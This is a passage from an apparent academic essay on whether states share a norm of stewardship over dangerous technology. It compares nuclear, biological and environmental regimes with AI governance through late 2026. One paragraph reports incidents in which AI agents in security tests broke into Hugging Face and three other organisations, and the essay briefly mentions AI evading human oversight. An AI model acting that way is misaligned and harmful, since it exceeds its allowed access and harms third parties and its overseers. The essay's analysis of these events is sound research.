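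States without the weapon must accept IAEA safeguards. Each government declares all its uranium and plutonium and records every movement. Inspectors check the records by measuring samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, before it could be made into one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one, so in 1997 the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information.

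Very few governments would have admitted foreign inspectors on these terms before 1945, but those that have done so since may have had several reasons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since been able to build one, but only ten have, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer puts much weight on shared norms, but also finds that effective controls mostly target physical assets, and bomb fuel is a physical asset. Japan and West Germany also had American protection. Sweden is better evidence for a norm, since it was neutral, had studied building a bomb, and signed the treaty in 1968 anyway.

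Walker, a British scholar of international relations, treats weapons of mass destruction as a central problem of international order in *A Perpetual Menace* (2012). He divides the nuclear order into two managed systems, one of deterrence and one of abstinence. Under deterrence, a few recognised states keep nuclear weapons to prevent war, under increasingly strict rules. Under abstinence, the other states give up their right to nuclear weapons in exchange for security, trade and technology. Each system supports the other, because states will not abstain for long if the holders do as they please.

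Nuclear stewardship is close to great power management. Since 1971, when Beijing took over China's seat at the UN, the five nuclear-weapon states have also been the five permanent members of the Security Council. The great powers' role is central to nuclear stewardship, whereas environmental stewardship had little effect on great power management. But the nuclear norm places the lightest demands on the states that hold most of the weapons, whereas the Rio bargain placed the heaviest demands on the countries that had done the most damage.

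One objection is that this order was a deal between superpowers that lasted as long as it suited them. Freedman, in *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order*, calls political order a top-down concept, though he allows that it can also result from favourable circumstances. Miller, in the volume by Miller and Legvold (2019), divides nuclear history into unmanaged competition until 1970, managed rivalry until 2000, and erosion since. But the Arms Control Association's *Building a Nuclear Order*, a review of Walker's book, describes how the main parts of the order survived repeated crises between 1973 and 1986, including an Indian nuclear test and the failure of American–Soviet arms talks.

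Some duties apply to all owners of civilian reactors. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. That September governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others of any accident likely to spread significant radiation across borders. Its rules are the same for strong and weak states, and it is one of the closest matches to the definition of stewardship.

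### The taboo on use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain this record. Fear of retaliation may have kept the superpowers from attacking each other, but the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in wars against countries that had none, such as Vietnam and Iraq. She attributed this partly to a taboo, a shared belief that using the weapons first is wrong. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo surrounding atomic weapons, which suggests that it constrained them.

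Other scholars consider "taboo" too strong a word. T. V. Paul calls it a tradition of non-use, which he says rests partly on leaders' concern for their reputation and could end if circumstances changed. In a survey experiment published in 2017 by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of the Americans sampled approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and avoid an invasion in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die. Public revulsion at using nuclear weapons may therefore be weaker than Tannenwald thought, though officials' own beliefs and their expectations of other governments probably matter more.

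Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine tested the belief that using nuclear weapons first is prohibited. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia accepted that sentence, and has presented its threats as warnings against attacks on itself. Judged by what governments say when a norm is inconvenient, the prohibition on first use survives, though a state that invokes it while making threats gives it little support.

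### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The rules on the size of arsenals are in much worse condition. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump insisted on a treaty that included China, but China refused to take part.

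The expiry of New START is a rough test of whether its limits were only a secondary institution. If the limits rested on a norm of restraint, as the convention on embassies rests on diplomacy, both governments would have kept to them or felt obliged to explain why not. Russia offered to keep to them. The United States refused, citing China's growing arsenal. In giving that reason, it accepted that limits are proper but made them conditional on a rival's conduct. A norm that each state may suspend until its rivals comply is much weaker than the unconditional duty in the Stockholm Declaration.

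The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the immediate cause to a sentence on Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft left out the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. References to keeping nuclear weapons under human control were also dropped, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

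Even so, states still use the language of special duty. An American official told the conference that all five states had responsibilities under Article VI, and a Chinese official accused the United States of shifting its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Both invoked the duty to criticize a rival, as Trump had used environmental complaints against China. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but follow-through is weak, a description that also fits climate policy.

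On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula from the Reagan and Gorbachev years, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, notes that the declaration has no timetable, limits or verification, and reports that Trump turned down Putin's renewed offer to respect the New START ceilings. It also explains that China resists inspection because openness would show an enemy where to aim. China has about 600 warheads, compared with stockpiles of 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia, and promises not to use them first, so enough of them must survive an attack for it to strike back.

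Any stewardship norm among armed rivals faces a serious difficulty, because a state's duty to let others check its conduct can conflict with keeping its weapons secure. A government may therefore refuse inspection even if it does not intend to cheat.

The duty to avoid accidents has held up better than the limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out many of the risk-reduction measures they negotiated in the Cold War. These include notifying each other of missile launches and running centres that exchange messages around the clock, which the Americans used to reassure Moscow on 11 September 2001. China has no launch-notification agreement with the United States, but it warned Washington and others before its 2024 and 2026 missile tests in the Pacific. No treaty required this, though China had an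 obvious interest in preventing a mistake.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes nuclear-armed states as turning to deterrence instead of cooperation. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, and the United States is building a large missile defence system. Nuclear-armed states are adding to their capabilities with no agreed rule on how much is enough.

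### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, two months before the Stockholm conference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons. The convention added a ban on developing, producing and stockpiling them, with no exemption for great powers. Its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Because the same microbes can be used for medicine or war, the convention prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, rather than listing banned organisms.

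Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prevent prohibited activity on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, in private laboratories as well as its own. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration uses nearly the same words for environmental harm, and it also makes states responsible for private activity.

But the convention has no inspectors and no verification body. Its parties did not create a support office until 2006, and it had three staff. The Soviet Union exploited this weakness by expanding its secret programme after it signed. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The lie is evidence that the norm had some force, since no Soviet leader defended a right to biological weapons.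 The episode also shows that a shared norm may offer little protection when nobody can check compliance.

Negotiations on a verification protocol failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might miss a hidden programme while exposing the secrets of legitimate companies and laboratories. A new working group was given a four-year task in 2022, and its last session is in December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), an observer's account of the August meeting, reports that delegates had nearly finished the passage on verification, which only lists possible topics for future discussion. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference warned that the whole process could implode without agreement.

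The parties also disagree about what they owe one another. Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that, without a protocol or institutional support, each party decides for itself what this requires. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August some states wanted easier access to materials and technology, while others defended their right to refuse transfers. Countries that lack an advanced technology tend to see a demand for stewardship as a demand that they go without it. Developing countries had made a similar complaint about environmental protection before Stockholm, and the nuclear and biological treaties both tried to address this kind of complaint by promising to share technology for peaceful use.

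### Precaution, modified organisms and geoengineering

Environmental law applies to technologies that have not yet caused serious harm and may never do so, mainly through the precautionary principle, which grew out of West German pollution law in the 1970s. Under the version that states adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments had already applied this reasoning to CFCs.

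The precautionary principle has stronger forms, in which whoever introduces a technology must first show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such forms are incoherent, because forbidding a technology carries risks too, such as the deaths a new medicine would have prevented. His objection hardly applies to the Rio version, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. But it is too weak to determine what a government should do, and its legal status is disputed, with the United States preferring to call it an "approach" rather than a principle.

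The Cartagena Protocol, which states adopted in 2000 under the biodiversity convention, turns precaution into a procedure for living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seed:

1. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporter notifies the importing country and supplies a risk assessment.
2. The importing country has 270 days to give its decision.
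3. It may refuse or set conditions even if the evidence of harm is incomplete.

The large trade in grain for food, feed and processing follows a lighter procedure, which exporters such as the United States and Canada fought for. The United States never joined the protocol, but its seed companies must meet the requirements of importing countries that did.

Decades of research have found no evidence that the approved genetically modified crops could cause mass harm, so the protocol is weak evidence about dangerous technology. But it shows that most states will accept an international duty to disclose a new technology's risks and wait for consent, even when those risks are unproven.

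Geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, fits the definition much better. One country spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could change rainfall in others. In 2008 the parties to the biodiversity convention asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation, in which ships spread iron to feed carbon-absorbing plankton, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. In 2010 they extended the request to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except small, controlled scientific studies. The 2010 text only "invites" governments to consider this, although many campaigners call it a moratorium. The United States is not a party to the convention.

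In 2012 a private company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Canada's environment ministry investigated after the iron was already in the water. After an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Both governments treated private experiments as their responsibility, but we can't infer from these cases what a great power would do if it decided to cool the planet.

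### One norm or several?

A single norm arguably underlies all these rules. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. In April 2004, soon after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to secure the related materials. The resolution covers all three technologies at once and binds even states that never signed the separate treaties.

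The principle that a state is responsible for what happens under its authority also appears outside weapons law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for the space activities of their private companies. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million towards the clean-up.

However, states accept these duties selectively. India belongs to the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Cartagena Protocol but rejects the NPT. The United States strongly supports the NPT but has not joined the Cartagena Protocol. If a single duty underlay all these treaties, a government that rejected one would have to reconcile this with its support for the others, and neither government seems to feel much need to. Diplomats also treat the subjects as separate fields, handling nuclear safeguards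 in Vienna, biological weapons in Geneva and biosafety in Montreal. This separation is some evidence against a shared norm if Wilson is right that practitioners' own understanding is the best evidence for an institution.

The gaps are stronger evidence. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The biological weapons ban did not forbid the experiments because their purpose was peaceful, and no treaty required the governments concerned to consult anyone. The United States later paused funding for some work of this kind, then resumed it under its own review system. If there were a general norm of stewardship, it should have covered such an obvious case, and states would at least have argued about how it applied. Instead they left the matter mostly to national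 policy.

Of the four parts of the test, the candidate norm does best on changes within states. Governments have set up nuclear regulators, admitted inspectors and passed laws on dangerous materials, and a few have given up weapons or plans for them. The norm also has many secondary institutions, but most of them can be explained without a general norm. For example, the five nuclear powers had good selfish reasons to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. The norm and older institutions have also adjusted to each other. Most states have given up a sovereign right to the most powerful weapon, and the great powers have accepted a duty to disarm in exchange for their privilege. But the great powers have influenced the norm more than it has influenced them, and with New START gone, the limits they accepted on their own forces have largely lapsed.

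States have never declared that all governments have a duty to control dangerous technology in general, as they did for protecting the environment at Stockholm, so a general norm of stewardship lacks an explicit statement. They have declared such a duty for particular weapons and hazards, usually after an accident, a scandal or an arms race had drawn attention to them.

Stewardship of dangerous technology is therefore not yet a primary institution. States have strong norms against using nuclear and biological weapons and against letting most others acquire them, and they widely expect each government to control dangerous activities under its authority. But they have not accepted that the most powerful holders of dangerous technology have a duty to limit what they build and let others check it.

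## How far has a shared norm of AI stewardship got?

States have never declared that all governments must control dangerous technology in general, but they have come closer with AI. In November 2023, before AI had caused any disaster, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in writing that the most capable systems could do catastrophic harm. A norm of AI stewardship would add that states have a duty to one another and to humanity to control dangerous AI developed under their authority.

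English School writers have published very little on AI. None of the School's well-known lists of primary institutions includes AI stewardship. Falkner and Buzan designed their framework for the environment, so applying the four-part test to AI goes beyond what they claim. Buzan's 2026 essay on the climate gives some reason to expect AI stewardship to do poorly on the test, because he counts AI among the technologies that encourage states to compete.

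### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. It covers both people who misuse AI and systems that fail to follow human intent.

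The Bletchley Declaration uses its strongest language about duty for developers. Those who build "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, through testing and other measures. Governments promised to cooperate, study the risks and write policies suited to their own circumstances. The heaviest responsibility therefore falls mostly on companies, whereas the Stockholm Declaration made environmental protection a duty of all governments. The Bletchley Declaration also does not make a government answerable to other states for what its companies do, as Stockholm's Principle 21 does for pollution.

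China joined the declaration but not the more practical agreement that followed. On the summit's second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and recognised the importance of working together on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows that the same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. By then safety was one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. On regulation, the leaders only "advocate for" frameworks that include "risk-based approaches", according to the text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

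Ministers from a larger group of countries went further at Seoul. In their statement (copy held by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications), they called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". They said AI could pose severe risks by helping terrorists and other non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. China did not sign this statement either. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

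The language of catastrophe disappeared at the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Britain's objection supports the norm to some extent, since Britain was asking for a more serious text, whereas Vance objected to putting safety first at all.

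Both countries endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as nonbinding. Within days 91 countries and international organisations had joined it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They included Russia, which had not been at Bletchley. The text, available as the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". It comes closest to stating a duty when it recognises "the importance of security in AI systems". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government could still endorse the declaration because it required nothing.

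The New Delhi declaration had roughly three times as many endorsers as Bletchley's, but it left out Bletchley's warning. India, which hosted the summit, and many of the new endorsers wanted affordable computing power and a share of AI's benefits, much as poor countries had wanted development at Stockholm. Environmental stewardship also became universal by accommodating such demands, but the governments at Rio did this by attaching conditions to the duty of stewardship, while those at New Delhi left the duty out.

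The UN General Assembly has been a little more demanding. In March 2024 it adopted without a vote a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by more than 120 countries, including China. It calls on all member states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Unlike the strongest words at Bletchley, this request is addressed to states. But the resolution excludes military AI, and its standard is human rights, so it would be hard to apply to a system that had broken no law before it helped someone make a pandemic virus. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, also without a vote, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

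These texts meet the first part of the test only in pieces. The warning about catastrophe is in a text that 28 countries endorsed, while the address to all states is in a text on a different subject.

### Panels, treaties and networks

Secondary institutions for AI have multiplied faster than one would expect from the declarations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian uses. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers to discuss AI, and the resolution set its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

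The resolution passed without a vote, but American policy soon hardened. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Setting up a panel to study AI shows little about whether states accept a duty of stewardship, because a government that only wants to make money from AI also needs to know what the technology does. Such a panel could still help to create that duty. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, four years before they signed the climate convention, and its reports gave negotiators a common account of the problem. At the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned a similar international report on AI safety from experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its first full edition appeared in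 January 2025.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding treaty on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. Parties must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party can also choose to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or to deal with them through other measures. The treaty is therefore loosest on armed forces and leading AI developers, the groups that a norm of AI stewardship would most need to cover.

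Governments cooperate on testing AI models through an international network. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, the leaders at Seoul agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They also decided to link the government institutes that examine advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco that November, and its members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. Members have tested the same models together and compared their methods. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

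The EU has gone furthest in turning concern about AI into law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that helps companies comply names chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as the risks they must examine.

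In substance, these rules are close to stewardship. However, the EU built the Act on its product-safety law, and an American company must comply if it wants European customers, whatever the US government thinks it owes Europeans.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Like the New Delhi declaration, his proposal was aimed largely at countries that fear being left out.

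None of these bodies checks whether a government is keeping dangerous AI under control on everyone else's behalf, as IAEA inspectors check uranium and plutonium. Most of them would make sense even if states cared about AI only for trade, research or the rights of their own citizens. The testing network is the best candidate for an institution that presupposes the norm, but its members removed the word "safety" from its name, which would have made the norm explicit.

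### Changes inside states

The strongest evidence for AI stewardship comes from domestic government, as it did for environmental stewardship before Stockholm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan followed in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada had institutes by the end of that year. No treaty required these institutes, so the governments acted from conviction, or at least from domestic worry.

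The institutes are much weaker than the environmental agencies that Sweden and the United States created. Within months of opening, the American Environmental Protection Agency could set limits and take polluters to court. The British institute can examine companies' models only if they agree. In 2025 the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments evidently no longer wanted to advertise "safety", though the institutes' work may not have changed.

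Legislation is uneven as well. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models. China has required a security assessment for many public chatbots since 2023, although much of that review concerns political content. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

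The United States now relies mainly on AI companies' own promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduced these terms to three instructions, the last of which was "police yourselves". The accord has no government-appointed auditor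 and no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord's key sentence, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and adds that customers and other citizens should be able to trust the result. This is closer to product safety than to stewardship. The accord also mentions a safe future for everyone and says the steps might one day become law, but the American government accepted no duty of its own in it, to Americans or to other states.

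Trump's stated reason is that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has also called AI "almost completely good" and said that "we have to watch it". So he accepts that AI calls for some care, but rejects the idea that other countries may have a say in how careful the United States is. He is therefore disputing the norm's validity, meaning whether it binds at all, rather than how it applies. This challenge is clearer than anything in his administration's statements on the environment, where he still appeals to shared standards when he criticises China.

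### The American–Chinese dialogue

Washington might accept a duty towards China, its main rival, even if it will not accept one to everyone. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their Washington summit in September 2026.

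The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

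An incident channel is the sort of arrangement a stewardship norm would produce. A warning about a runaway AI agent would serve the same purpose as the nuclear accident warnings that governments have owed one another since Chernobyl. But the September announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a direct channel as an aim of the talks, along with sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

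Xi has spoken more like a trustee than Trump has. At the Washington summit he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI stays under human control, as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. This is the language of great power management, in which strength brings special duties. In Shenzhen on 19 November he again asked for joint efforts against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China gives up little by talking of responsibility while it is behind in AI, because any restraint would limit the leading country more. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

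After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead in AI at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Stewardship requires a state to share enough information for others to judge whether it is taking care. A government that sees its models mainly as a lead to protect will be reluctant to do that, much as China is reluctant to show inspectors where its missiles are.

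The most definite result so far concerns war. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). He first applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which is far narrower and would leave many decisions to machines. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

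Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the rules define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human who has ten seconds to approve a target is still involved in the decision, which would satisfy the agreement as Bessent describes it.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. Chinese officials threatened countermeasures. The summit between Trump and Xi that week produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expected the two sides to make progress on farm trade much more easily than on AI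 or chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He argued that the American lead was itself the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Other governments can accept this argument only if they trust the United States, and it gives China a strong reason to try to catch up.

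These events have so far brought little of the fourth part of the test, adjustment between the new norm and older institutions. States have given up no sovereignty, and the New Delhi declaration expressly respects it. Chip controls have departed from market rules, but to protect national security rather than humanity. The one possible change is in war, where the two strongest powers have said that people should make some decisions. The environmental norm never got that far into military affairs, so even an unwritten understanding is notable, but a later president could drop it without withdrawing from anything.

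### Pressure from outside governments

Scientists and campaigners have pushed governments on AI much as they did on the environment. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit took place less than six months later. In October 2025 another statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the speed of AI development in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down.

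The incidents of 2026 gave the campaigners examples to cite. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

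Governments responded to the break-ins, but treated them mainly as a failure of companies to manage their products. The White House accord commits companies to controls that stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and the American–Chinese announcement came after weeks of public calls for stricter rules. Under a rule like Principle 21, an attack on a company in another country would also be a matter between the two governments, and the state where the agents came from would have to account for it. The proposed incident channel is the closest thing to such a rule, but it covers only two countries.

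The pressure continued after Shenzhen. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Environmental campaigners spent decades trying to gain influence inside governments and companies, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who run the laboratories. Their position makes the warnings credible, but it also makes it easier for a sceptical politician to ask why they do not stop developing it.

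### AI and the environment compared

| | Environment, 1968 | Environment, 1972 | Environment, 1992 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | None; the UN agrees to hold a conference | "The duty of all Governments" | The same duty, with different burdens for rich and poor | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility"; no general duty on states |
| Breadth of support | Unanimous General Assembly | 113 countries at Stockholm; Soviet Union absent | 172 governments at Rio | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; 91 countries and organisations for the weaker New Delhi text |
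| Secondary institutions | Treaties on wildlife, fisheries and oil; no UN environment body | UNEP | UNEP, ozone treaties, climate and biodiversity conventions | UN panel and Dialogue, a human rights treaty, a testing network, EU rules |
| National bodies | Sweden's agency and few others | About a dozen agencies and ministries | Ministries in a large share of countries | Roughly ten testing institutes, mostly without power to regulate |
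| Older institutions | Little change | Sovereignty qualified by responsibility for harm abroad | Diplomacy and law changed; trade beginning to change | An unwritten understanding on human control in war |
| United States | Building its first national laws | Helps to lead and to pay | Takes part, resists new obligations | Rejects global governance, relies on voluntary promises |

Agreement on a duty of stewardship for AI is closer to where it stood for the environment in 1968 than in 1972. AI's institutions are further along than the environment's were in 1968, since governments have already created a UN panel, a binding treaty and a group of national institutes. Unusually, AI has acquired these organisations without agreement on what they are for, whereas environmental stewardship got its declaration and its UN programme in the same year. There is some hope that the norm will develop, because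 Spandler argues that secondary institutions can strengthen a norm, and because change has been fast, with almost everything in the last column dating from after the spring of 2023.

By the four-part test, AI stewardship is not a primary institution, and it is not yet an emerging one in the sense Falkner applied to the environment in 2012. So far there is a warning that the leading powers once endorsed and a handful of government bodies that take it seriously. The UN resolutions that called the Stockholm conference and created the Global Dialogue both passed without opposition and brought all member states together to talk about a new danger. But the Dialogue's mandate is only to discuss, while the diplomats who prepared for Stockholm had to write a declaration.

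## Where does the comparison between the environment and AI hold, and where does it fail?

In 1972, four years after the UN agreed to hold a conference on the environment, governments declared a duty to protect it. AI is now roughly where the environment was in 1968, but it is reasonable to expect a similar declaration soon only if the conditions that helped the environmental norm also exist for AI. Some do, but most of the large differences make an AI norm harder to establish.

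### Alarm, borders and lobbies

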